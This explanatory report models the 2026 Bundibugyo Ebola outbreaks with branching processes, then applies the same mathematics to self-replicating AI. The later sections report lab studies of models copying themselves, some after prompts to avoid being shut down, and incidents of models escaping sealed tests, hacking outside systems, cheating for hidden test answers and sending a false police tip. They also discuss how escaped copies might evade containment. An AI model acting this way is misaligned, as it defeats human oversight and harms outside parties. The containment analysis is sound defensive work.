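Kaseya also said that more than 80% of new confirmed cases had not been on any contact list, a figure that doesn't depend on how many contacts a case ought to have. If 20% were listed and health workers followed 82% of those, about 16% of new cases were under observation when they fell ill.

The tracing probability is somewhat higher than 16%, because it covers only people infected by a case that tracers know about. If tracers knew of half of all infectors, it would be about 33%. Using the follow-up rate as the tracing probability would give about 80%. The tracing probability could be lower than 33%, because infected contacts may be more likely than others to avoid health workers. In May, several listed contacts fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them.

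Meeting the 95% target for follow-up would, on its own, raise the share of new cases under observation only from 16% to 19%. Listing 40% of future cases as contacts instead of 20%, with follow-up unchanged, would raise it to 33%. Kaseya told Reuters that even 50 to 70 new cases a day would be less worrying if they came from the contact lists, because health workers would then know where the virus was spreading.

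### Uganda's 20 cases

Uganda declared its outbreak on the same day as Congo. A 59-year-old man from Congo had gone to a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died there on 14 May. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the timeline and dates the virus's arrival to 8 May, when the earliest confirmed case crossed the border. A community leader alerted the health ministry on 14 May, and a laboratory confirmed the virus the next day. The ministry appointed an incident commander within three hours and completed its first set of response measures by 16 May.

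Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that an isolation unit in Kampala began admitting people within six hours. On the day of the confirmation, the private hospital phoned one of its nurses and told her to isolate at home until an ambulance came. She later tested positive and recovered. Doctors had not recognised Ebola while the first patient was alive, so Uganda's response was fast mainly after the alert.

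By early July, Uganda had confirmed 20 cases. Fifteen people had caught the virus in Congo and five in Uganda, all through known links to imported cases. Tracers had listed 831 contacts. According to PBS's *Uganda declares itself Ebola free as Congo continues to struggle* (2026), the health ministry reported that all identified contacts had gone into institutional quarantine, which is much stricter than a daily visit. Each imported case led to an average of 0.33 local infections, compared with 2.9 for each traveller who carried Ebola out of West Africa in 2014 and 2015.

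Fifteen introductions are enough to test whether Uganda was just lucky. Without any control measures, 15 separate chains would all die out about 3% of the time if R were 2.5 and k were 0.16, and about 28% of the time if R were 1.37, the 2012 estimate of R0, with the same k. Luck is therefore a poor explanation unless R is low, and the epidemic in Congo is some evidence that it isn't.

Uganda declared the outbreak over on 28 July, and WHO and its African partner agency confirmed the end on 27 August. The later date is 42 days after the last patient, an imported case, left hospital on 16 July, according to AABB's *Uganda Declares End to Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

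### The virus in France, Kenya and Nigeria

Three more countries detected imported cases later in the year. The times in the table run from the first known patient's arrival to laboratory confirmation.

| Country | Arrival to confirmation | Contacts followed | Infections passed on there | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 7 days | 831 | 5 | Officially over since August |
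| France | 1 day | 5 | None | Patient recovered |
| Kenya | 3 days | At least 118 | Uncertain | Waiting period ends on 24 December at the earliest |
| Nigeria | 17 days | 62 | None | All contacts cleared by 13 November |

The French patient was a doctor who had been treating people with the virus in Ituri and reported symptoms on landing in Paris. *An imported case of Bundibugyo virus infection, France, June 2026* (Mailhe, Pannetier and colleagues, 2026) describes all five contacts as low-risk. Like the doctor in New York in 2014, the patient knew what to look for, which removed most of the delay.

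The traveller who brought the virus to Kenya did less to help contain it. allAfrica's *Kenya Confirms First Ebola Case as Patient Returns From DRC* (2026) reports that he had been ill for about a month and had visited several health facilities in Congo. He then travelled by road to Uganda and flew to Nairobi on 3 October. Health workers initially identified 28 contacts. By 26 October, 20 people had completed quarantine and 98 were still in it, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Twenty contacts of Kenya’s first Ebola case released from quarantine* (2026).

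The traveller died, but allAfrica's *Kenya Begins 42-Day Countdown Towards Ebola-Free Status After Discharging Last Patient* (2026) reports that the last patient went home in November, so there was at least one other case, possibly someone he had infected. The 42-day wait began on 12 November, so it is too early to count Kenya as a success. Its health secretary claimed a tracing rate of 100%, but according to allAfrica's *Kenya Could Be Declared Ebola-Free After 42 Days* (2026), that meant all identified contacts. Congo's follow-up rate measures the same thing, and neither figure shows whether any contacts were never identified.

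Nigeria was the slowest of the four to confirm its case. EconoTimes' *Nigeria Reports No Symptoms Among 53 Ebola Contacts as Patient Improves* (2026) reports that a 42-year-old woman arrived in Abuja from Uganda on 3 October. She spent several days in a private hospital before a laboratory confirmed the virus on 20 October. Yet all 62 of her contacts completed 21 days of monitoring without infection, according to NigerianEye's *Ebola* (2026). In 2014, Lagos recognised its first case within three days of the traveller's arrival, but that patient still infected about a dozen people.

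Nigeria's better result in 2026 didn't come from faster recognition. The woman may have been incubating the virus for much of the 17 days, when she couldn't infect anyone, and many cases never infect anyone. One introduction is very weak evidence about the value of speed, so Uganda's 15 introductions are more informative.

The Nigerian case also makes it uncertain whether Uganda was still free of the virus. The woman flew from Uganda five weeks after the official end of its outbreak, and by late October investigators had not found out where she was infected. If she was infected in Uganda, the virus had returned there undetected.

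### How much of the difference was speed

Congo had 12,550 cases and Uganda had 20, but the two countries differed in much besides the speed of their responses. Armed conflict in Ituri kept surveillance teams from moving freely and delayed laboratory samples. WHO recorded 12 attacks on health care between 17 May and 12 August, and its December update still lists insecurity, displacement and community fear among the obstacles. People who fear the response are less likely to come forward or name their contacts. These conditions would have kept Rc high even if the response had begun in March.

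The lack of a licensed vaccine is a weaker explanation, because Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria didn't have one either. Kampala's laboratory could identify Bundibugyo while Bunia's could not, but a test that misses the virus does its harm by delaying the response. The failed tests are therefore a cause of Congo's slow start rather than a separate explanation for the different outcomes.

Uganda also had an easier outbreak to control. Most of its imported patients came for specialist care, so they went to hospitals, where staff could recognise the disease. Laboratories confirmed all but two of the 15 after the declaration, when the country was on alert. Uganda had also heard informally of suspected cases in Ituri before its own first case, and it had built up laboratories and trained teams over nearly two decades of similar outbreaks. Kayiwa and colleagues credit the rapid response with limiting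 transmission, but many participants in their review had worked on it. They acknowledge that participants may have wanted to present the response favourably, and that the results may not apply where the virus is spreading locally.

Earlier outbreaks in Congo are a fairer comparison in one respect, because they happened in the same country. Congo contained the Bundibugyo virus in 2012 after 59 cases, and another Ebola outbreak in 2025 after 64, each within about three months of the declaration, so its health services can stop Ebola. But the outbreak of 2018 to 2020, in the same region as the present one, reached more than 3,300 cases. Like the 2026 outbreak, it combined armed conflict with late detection, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, though the combination looks especially dangerous.

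The model can separate them because we can change the head start in it while everything else stays the same. As long as Rc follows the same course, the average number of later cases is proportional to the number of active cases when control begins. The 50-death and 200-death versions are three weeks apart, so starting control three weeks earlier would have left about a quarter as many cases. On that basis, Congo would have had roughly 3,000 confirmed cases by 2 December instead of 12,550. Three weeks also passed between the first known patient's symptoms and the declaration.

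That estimate relies on the model's R0 of about 2.5. If R0 was 1.37, the outbreak grew much more slowly in its first months, and starting three weeks earlier would have prevented only about a third of the cases. In either case, late detection can reasonably explain several thousand infections, but not the whole gap between Congo and Uganda.

An earlier start might also have lowered Rc by giving tracers a manageable number of contacts. Tracers in Uganda had to follow 47 contacts of the first patient there, according to *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). If each of the 246 suspected cases in May had as many, tracers would have needed to find more than 10,000 people on the first day. It is uncertain how much a shorter list would have helped in Ituri, because tracers also had to reach people during a conflict. If Rc had still settled near 1, as it appears to have done since the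 summer, Congo would still have had an outbreak in December, though a much smaller one.

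## From infections to self-copying programs: what carries over

A branching process requires only that cases produce more cases, so it can describe self-copying programs as well as infections. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) reports a warning from the AI company Anthropic that self-replicating AI may come soon, but considers the threat less new than it seems. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, have spread across the internet since 1988. Researchers worked out how fast defenders must respond to worms long before there were AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

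### How fast defenders had to stop a worm

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses and infected any machine it found with a particular flaw in its web server software. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated two defences against a similar worm that tried ten addresses a second. Under blacklisting, all other machines ignore an infected machine once defenders identify it. Under content filtering, defenders find a pattern that identifies the worm, and every machine then blocks it from any source. The team counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95% of runs, the worm infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

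Blacklisting met this standard only if defenders reacted to each infection within 20 minutes, whereas filtering allowed up to two hours. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one address in 11,930 is vulnerable, so an infected machine trying ten addresses a second finds a victim every 20 minutes on average. Blacklisting it after 20 minutes therefore leaves an Rc of 1.

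The reaction time is an isolation delay for blacklisting but a response delay for filtering, after which Rc falls to zero. In two hours, one infected machine leads to an average of about 400 infected machines, still only 0.1% of the vulnerable machines.

Faster worms leave much less time to respond. To limit infection to 10% of vulnerable machines, filtering had to begin within 18 minutes for a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, and within two minutes for one a hundred times as fast. Moore and colleagues concluded that detection and response would have to be automatic.

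All these results assume that every machine takes part in the defence. When only 75% of customer networks filtered Code Red, starting after the same two hours, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%. The 100 largest providers carried 99.7% of the routes between networks, but they could not keep infections by the worm ten times as fast below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Nobody cleans the infected machines in this simulation, so each one keeps spreading the worm through the few open routes all day, and small gaps in the filtering matter much more than they would if machines stopped being infectious.

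### A cap on connections

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) proposed letting each computer contact at most M different addresses over a period of weeks. A computer that reaches the cap goes offline until somebody has checked it thoroughly. This defence doesn't depend on anybody noticing the worm. If a random address is vulnerable with probability p, an infected machine infects Mp others on average, so the worm is certain to die out if M is no larger than 1/p. That limit is 11,930 addresses for Code Red and 35,791 for Slammer, another worm, which could infect only about 120,000 machines.

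A cap of 10,000 addresses per machine gives Code Red an Rc of 0.84. Starting from ten infected machines, the worm infects about 60 in total on average, and no more than 150 with 95% probability. A cap of 5,000 lowers that 95% limit to 27. In 1,000 simulated outbreaks with the higher cap, the totals closely matched the branching process's predictions. The cap would rarely restrict normal use. Among 1,645 computers at a research laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 addresses in a month, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

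Because the cap limits the total number of contacts, not their speed, it also stops a worm that spreads slowly to avoid attention. But it has to cover nearly every machine. Suppose 1% of vulnerable machines have no cap, and each tries ten addresses a second for a day before somebody cleans it. Each uncapped machine then infects about 72 others, which raises the overall Rc from 0.84 to about 1.55.

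The cap also relies on the worm choosing addresses at random. Moore and colleagues mention a hypothetical worm that carries a complete list of vulnerable machines. Almost every contact it made would succeed, so a cap of 10,000 would be useless. An AI agent that could search for suitable machines would probably be more like this worm than like Code Red.

### What would count as a case

An escaped copy is a running copy of an AI system that is outside its developer's control and can make further copies. The table pairs each epidemic term with its nearest equivalent for escaped copies.

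| Epidemic term | Equivalent for escaped copies | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One escaped copy | Close if copies run separately, loose if they share an account or a remote model |
| Offspring | A new copy that runs and can itself make copies | Close |
| First symptoms | The first outward sign, such as an unexplained bill or a very large file transfer | Loose, because there may be no sign |
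| Detection | Somebody who can act learns that the copy is running | Close |
| Isolation | Shutting the copy down, or cutting it off from networks, money and passwords | Fairly close, but stored files may survive |
| Contact | A machine or account that the copy has reached and may have copied itself to | Loose |
| Contact list | Payment, hosting and access records | Loose |

Offspring need a strict definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying, without human supervision, a complete, working replica that includes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its program code and the software it needs to run. A copied weights file that has never been run is therefore not yet a case, though it could become one later.

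What the copies depend on also matters. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) distinguishes agents built on models that anyone can download from agents that use a model on the developer's computers. The first kind has to copy the model's weights. The second copies only the surrounding program and its settings, which is much quicker, but all the copies stop working if the developer blocks their access. A thousand such copies could therefore count as a thousand cases when estimating the damage, but as a single case when calculating the chance of ending them all.

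In some incidents, instructions spread rather than a model. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes simulations in which agents took in malicious instructions and copied them into their emails and files, where other agents could pick them up. A case would then be an agent carrying the instructions. OpenAI, which ran the simulations, saw no effects outside them.

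Records are in some ways better than human memory for tracing contacts. A payment account that rented 20 servers can lead investigators to all 20, much as backward tracing from one wedding guest leads to the rest, and records don't fade after a week as memories can. But a copy on a hacked machine leaves no rental payment, and the machine's owner may not know it is there. The tracing probability is again the product of several probabilities: that a company kept the record, that it hands the record over, that the record is enough to identify the next machine, and that whoever runs that machine acts.

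Quarantine would mean suspending machines that might hold a copy of the program. As with quarantined people, most of these machines could be uninfected, because many customers of computing companies move large models for ordinary reasons.

### Where the assumptions break down

For self-copying software, R is the average number of new copies each copy makes. It equals the number of suitable machines a copy tries before somebody stops it, multiplied by its chance of success on each. Both can change abruptly, so R may not stay constant during an outbreak. Repairing a flaw can protect thousands of machines at once, and the easiest targets may run out early, so R may fall faster than it would for an infection, making containment easier. But R could also rise, making containment harder, if copies obtained money, found a new flaw or switched to a better model. An estimate of R from the first few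 copies could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

Contact tracing already violates the assumption that cases are independent, and shared weaknesses would violate it more for software. Suppose defenders have a 60% chance of stopping each of ten copies before it copies itself. If the copies are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If all ten rely on one hosting account, so that they are stopped together or not at all, the chance is 60%. For a given average chance of stopping a copy, shared weaknesses therefore make it easier to end the whole outbreak, though they also make the result less predictable.

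Copies that help each other would lower that average chance. Some evidence suggests that AI agents can coordinate in public without anyone planning it. Ellison, writing for the news site Forkast, describes more than 1,200 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models and made over 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in June 2026. They shared answers, pooled research and got around restrictions on what they could post. Copies that shared passwords or restarted one another in the same way would be harder to contain than independent ones, although sharing answers is not self-copying.

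Permanent removal is a reasonable assumption for most patients in an outbreak, who either die or recover with some immunity. A cleaned computer can be infected again unless somebody also repairs the flaw. After Code Red, according to Moore and colleagues, it took 16 days for most machines to be repaired, and thousands were still unrepaired six weeks later. A stored copy of the weights can also start a new chain after defenders have shut down every running copy, so a count of zero running copies may not mean the outbreak is over. If anyone can download the model, the number of possible restarts has no obvious limit. Even if defenders had a 90% chance of containing each restart, they would have only a 12% chance of containing twenty in a row.

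The branching process also assumes that the spreader doesn't react to the response. A virus can evolve, but it can't deliberately change its behavior to avoid containment. An AI system could change its methods after defenders blocked one, or stop all visible activity for a month. Worms already pose simple versions of this problem. If a worm changes its code in every copy, for example, no single pattern identifies it, and filtering becomes no better than blacklisting. Adaptation makes containment harder, but a copy that stays quiet to hide makes fewer new copies per week, which gives defenders more time. If it also stays hidden for longer, though, it may produce just as many in the end.

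### Hardware and money

The biggest advantage for defenders is that large models can't run on most computers. Code Red took up little space and could infect any machine with the right flaw. The largest open model tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two specialised AI chips. The paper identifies finding vulnerable machines with such chips as the likely main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory. If only 3,600 machines on the internet were suitable, one-hundredth as many as for Code Red, a random search would have to try about 1.2 million addresses to find each one. A targeted search would do better, but it would still have far fewer machines to find.

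Moving so much data may also attract attention. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. But Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine at the places best able to run a model, so this is less of a safeguard there.

A copy could rent a machine instead of breaking into one. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a machine to run their largest model at $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,600 to $5,800 a month. A copy that pays its own rent has to earn that much to keep running and twice as much to support one offspring. If the average copy earns less than its rent, the population shrinks unless copies can steal computing time or money. Every payment also creates a record and gives a company a chance to refuse the customer.

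These advantages are getting smaller. Two smaller models in the same study ran on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested several AI models with cheap television boxes, giving different models different roles. Anthropic suggested that small models might soon be able to spread among household devices, but the experiments did not show an autonomous worm spreading in the real world. Household devices far outnumber AI servers, so a capable model that could run on them would remove much of the protection that scarce hardware now gives. But if the small copies still needed a larger model elsewhere, defenders could stop them all by cutting off the larger one.

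### What AI systems have managed so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has documented a self-sustaining population of escaped AI copies. But in laboratories, AI systems have carried out every step of copying a model to another machine, and their success rates have risen quickly.

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing time and passing identity checks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access. The institute found no evidence of models trying to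 copy themselves spontaneously.

If a process has four stages and each independently succeeds 60% of the time, all four succeed only 13% of the time. A score of 60% on separate tests can therefore overstate the chance of completing the whole process. The tests are also simpler than the real tasks.

Air and colleagues combined the stages. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy a model onto it and start the model running. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). Both installed another company's open model because they had no access to their own weights. When open models were the agents, they copied themselves, with success rates of up to 33%.

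The new copies could sometimes repeat the process. The largest open model succeeded 19% of the time at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three. In a separate demonstration, a smaller model copied itself across three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

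This shows that a chain is possible, but not whether it would grow, because each copy had just one target. At a success rate of 19%, a copy would have to try more than five suitable machines, on average, for R to be above 1. At 81%, two would be enough. Success was also easier in the experiment than it would be in the real world, because the researchers gave the agent its target's address, and the target had suitable chips, a single simple flaw and no active defences.

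A system that can copy itself is dangerous only if something leads it to do so, and researchers have usually supplied the reason. According to *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as an instruction to avoid being killed. This is stronger evidence that models will follow such prompts than that they will escape unprompted, but a person who wanted to release a self-copying system could give the same instruction. Researchers have also built a prototype AI-driven worm that learns as it spreads. Mogensen (2026) presents it in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* as a way to prepare for such attacks.

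In 2026, AI systems got out of their test environments in real incidents, but getting out is different from establishing a population. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models under test at OpenAI broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Scientific American explains that the agent was looking for hidden answers to its test, and quotes an expert who considers this cheating rather than going rogue. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reported the same month that one Claude model had uploaded malicious code, which ran on 15 outside systems before it was removed. Those systems ran ordinary malicious code rather than copies of Claude, so they don't count as offspring.

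The developers' safety reports give further reasons for concern, mostly about hacking. OpenAI (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. In its system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's earlier risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists a model copying itself out of the company and operating on its own as one possible route to harm.

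Better hacking would help with the hardest real-world step, but it doesn't guarantee successful copying. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 broke into the target in every run it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 16% of those runs.

A model could also run without permission inside its developer's own systems. According to Wiblin's summary, a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that models could now operate small "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. Such a deployment wouldn't face the main obstacles to spreading outside, which are finding hardware and earning money. But the company owns the machines and can inspect them or switch them off, so it would have far more control than it would over copies spread across strangers' computers.

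## How quickly defenders would have to respond to a few escaped AI copies

Suppose three escaped copies of an AI system are running on strangers' computers and nobody has noticed them. The response-delay formula gives the chance that all three chains of copies end if an organised response starts after a delay of T. Nobody has measured how fast escaped copies would multiply or disappear, so the rates used here and the chances calculated from them are illustrative.

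Each copy makes a new copy once a day on average (a = 1). Before the response, each copy stops running at a rate of 0.5 a day (b = 0.5), perhaps because its rent runs out or somebody wipes the machine. It therefore lasts two days on average and makes two new copies, so R0 is 2. The response raises the rate of removal to 0.9 a day. That leaves an Rc of 1.11, and a chain starting from one copy then has a 90% chance of dying out. For three independent chains, with T in days, the formula becomes

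chance of containment = [(0.05 + 0.4e^(−T/2)) / (0.1 + 0.4e^(−T/2))]³

| Response delay | All three chains already over | Average copies running if not | Chance of containment if not | Chance of containment overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 1.7 days | 5% | 7 | 52% | 54% |
| 5 days | 11% | 41 | 15% | 24% |
| 10 days | 12% | about 510 | 1% | 14% |

The overall chance of containment can't fall below 12.5%, because each chain has a 50% chance of dying out without any response. With a ten-day delay the chance is 14%, almost all of it from chains that would have died out anyway. The chance falls below one-half at a delay of about two days. Even an immediate response fails 27% of the time, because Rc is still above 1.

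Undercounting the copies at the start can do as much harm as responding late. If defenders counted three copies but there were really six, an immediate response would succeed 53% of the time, about the same as a response to three copies that started 1.7 days late.

### Deadlines in doubling times

The delay appears in the formula only in (a − b)T, which is proportional to the number of times the copies double before the response. The rest of the formula depends on the ratios between the rates. So if copying and removal both become seven times slower, every deadline becomes seven times longer.

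| Average time to make a copy | Doubling time | Chance falls to 50% | Chance falls to 24% | Chance falls to 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 83 minutes | 2 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| One day | 33 hours | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| One week | 9.7 days | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |

A deadline in days is therefore of little use unless defenders know the doubling time. A team that always responds after two days has a 70% chance of containing the weekly copies and a 51% chance of containing the daily ones. Its chance of containing the hourly copies is practically no higher than the 12.5% chance that they are contained by luck alone.

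The table overstates defenders' chances against hourly copies, because its figures are based on shutting those copies down 24 times as fast as daily ones. If defenders still needed 27 hours for each copy, as in the daily example, each hourly copy would make about 27 others first. All three chains would then end only about once in 19,000 tries, even if defenders started immediately. For weekly copies, the table understates defenders' chances. If those copies stopped running at a rate of 0.5 a day without any response, each would make only 0.29 new ones on average, and they would die out by themselves.

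In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study by Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that small models spreading among household devices might take days to double in number. If the doubling time were three days and the other ratios stayed as in the example, defenders would have about four and a half days before their chance of containing the outbreak fell below one-half.

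### When shutdown outpaces copying

If the response removes copies at 1.2 a day instead of 0.9, the average copy lasts 20 hours and makes 0.83 new ones. Because Rc is below 1, every chain is certain to end, and the delay affects only how much damage the copies do before then. Each copy running when the response starts leads to five more on average, so a five-day delay leads to about 180 further copies after that point and a ten-day delay to about 2,200.

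Faster removal can therefore help more than an earlier start. With the five-day delay and a removal rate of 0.9 a day, a copy survives the response for 26.7 hours on average, and the chance of containment is 24%. Halving the delay raises that chance to 45%. Cutting the average survival time to 24.5 hours, with the delay still at five days, raises the chance to 58%, and cutting the survival time below 24 hours makes containment certain. Faster removal reduces the number of offspring every copy has, as a shorter isolation delay does.

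The advantage is this large only because Rc in the example is already close to 1. For a weaker response with a removal rate of 0.6 a day, the same proportional improvement would raise the chance of containment only from 13% to 14%.

### Copies that defenders miss

The certainty of extinction also depends on finding nearly every copy. Suppose defenders remove the copies they find at 1.2 a day but never find a share m of them, which carry on making two new copies each. Then

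Rc = 0.83(1 − m) + 2m

Rc is above 1 if m, the share of copies that defenders miss, is more than about 14%. If they miss 20%, Rc is 1.07. With 40 copies running when the response starts, this lowers the chance of containment from 100% to about 11%.

Shutting down the known copies faster helps only up to a point. Even if defenders removed them instantly, they could miss no more than half of all copies if they wanted to be sure of containing the outbreak. The same rule applies to isolating infected people. The formula also holds only if the offspring of a missed copy are as easy to find as any others. If hidden copies spread only to equally hidden machines, they form a separate population with a reproduction number of 2, and a single one has a 50% chance of establishing itself, however well defenders deal with the rest.

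Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a system working against its pursuers could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart them when the pursuers relax. The paper therefore separates containment, which stops the spread, from "threat neutralization", which removes the threat before life returns to normal. If defenders lifted the emergency measures too early, they would have to contain the system again, though they would know what to look for.

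### How long real responses have taken

No government or company has yet had to respond to a population of escaped copies, so the available evidence concerns other kinds of AI incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own web access. None of these incidents involved self-replication, and Anthropic judged their effects on the outside world to be minimal.

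One case shows how long such an action can go unreported. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages on 18 July. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form as though it might have information. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. They first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model filled in the form. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

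In 81 days, three copies that multiplied at the weekly rate would have grown to nearly 1,000 on average. But this comparison is unfavorable to defenders, because the tip was a single harmless-looking form, whereas escaped copies would keep using computing power and sending data, and anyone who found them would treat the matter as far more urgent. The 81 days also include both noticing the tip and reporting it, and both would have had to happen quickly to help.

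Break-ins are a better comparison because they are serious enough for people to act on at once. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives dates for three cases in which Claude got into outside organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet access. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had found all three cases by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

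About three months passed before anybody looked, and the victims were warned four days after the search began. A reason to look in April would have saved those three months, while faster investigators would have saved only a day or two. If escaped copies followed the same pattern, nearly all of the delay would come from defenders not knowing there was anything to respond to.

Anthropic's first scan also missed a fourth break-in, from January, because it left out the relevant records. The company found the break-in in August, about seven months after it happened, then checked about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If defenders missed one copy in four, Rc would stay above 1 in the example with faster removal, although four incidents are far too few to estimate how often a search fails.

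These incidents did not involve self-replication either. According to Anthropic, each run involved a single copy of Claude, which didn't try to work with other agents or hide the evidence. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Somebody watching live could have stepped in before the two-day mark, when the chance of containing the daily copies falls to one-half, but nobody was watching. A copy that tried to hide would probably be harder to find afterwards.

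Automatic defences were much quicker. The malicious code that Claude spread to 15 outside systems was a package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour. If the package had been a self-copying AI, defenders would already have faced 15 running copies. With a 90% chance of ending each chain, they would have had a 21% chance of ending all 15. Removing the package stopped new downloads but did nothing about machines that had already run it, or about the passwords that Claude had taken from one of them.

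### Whether defenders could keep up

Zhou and Freeman give one of the best reasons to think defenders might fail. Nobody could shut off copies on television boxes and smart ovens from one central point. In their tests, a model with nine billion weights, small by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps of copying but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

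A slow doubling time helps defenders only if they remove copies faster than the copies multiply. Suppose each copy on a household device makes another every four days, and normally runs for 20 days before the owner replaces or resets the device. Copies then double about every three and a half days. If a public campaign persuades owners to clean their devices after 6.7 days on average, Rc is still 1.67, and even an immediate campaign has only a 22% chance of containing three copies. Owners would have to act within four days on average to bring Rc to 1, which seems a lot to ask while their devices still work.

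The design of the copies could make them easier to stop. Zhou and Freeman note that a copy might carry its weights or download them again from a public site. If it downloads them, the site can block the file and stop new copies everywhere at once. If it carries them, defenders have to find the devices or repair the flaw that let the copies in. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises making devices harder to infect and also preparing for a world in which such copies are "here to stay".

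Sceptics think that escaped copies would be too fragile to need a fast response. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an expert points to the deliberately planted weaknesses in one laboratory study. Outside the laboratory, copies would also have to find scarce hardware and pay rent. In the model's terms, R0 could be below 1 before anybody responds, in which case defenders would have no deadline. If each copy in the daily example stopped running at a rate of 1.1 a day without any help from defenders, three escaped copies would lead to about 33 in total on average, including the original three, and then die out.

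This argument is strong for large models but weaker for small ones on household devices. Better models would also succeed more often, so the fragility of today's models offers little protection against them. A person who wanted to spread such a system could improve it and release it again after each failure.

The reason a copy was made also affects how easily defenders could stop it. In Wiblin's account of METR's 2026 report, a model might take extra computing power because training rewards it for solving problems by whatever means it can find. A copy made for that reason may not try to hide from investigators or survive once the task is over, so it would be easier to stop than a copy that somebody had instructed to evade defenders.

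RAND, an American research institute, has studied what governments could do if the early response failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The options are shutting down the global internet, using specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system, and setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics. According to *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about Vermeer's research, each has a mixed chance of success and risks serious collateral damage.

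The first few days matter so much because the measures powerful enough to stop a large outbreak would become acceptable only once the outbreak was large. Nobody would shut down the internet over three copies. In the model, an internet shutdown works by slowing the copying. If it cut copying in the daily example from one a day to 0.4, every chain would end without any faster removal, provided the shutdown lasted until the last copy stopped. With 500 copies running and their number falling by about 10% a day, that would take well over a month.

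RAND's work on preparation is more useful for a small outbreak. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The example supports both concerns, since responders who spent a few days arguing about whether three copies were an emergency would lose most of their chance of ending them.

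Gruetzemacher argues that responses shouldn't depend on early detection and should still work when detection and verification are poor. That is reasonable for measures that affect every machine at once, such as shutting down a network or cutting power to data centres, although these measures also do the most damage to everyone else. It is much less convincing for removing copies one by one, because defenders can't remove copies they don't know about.

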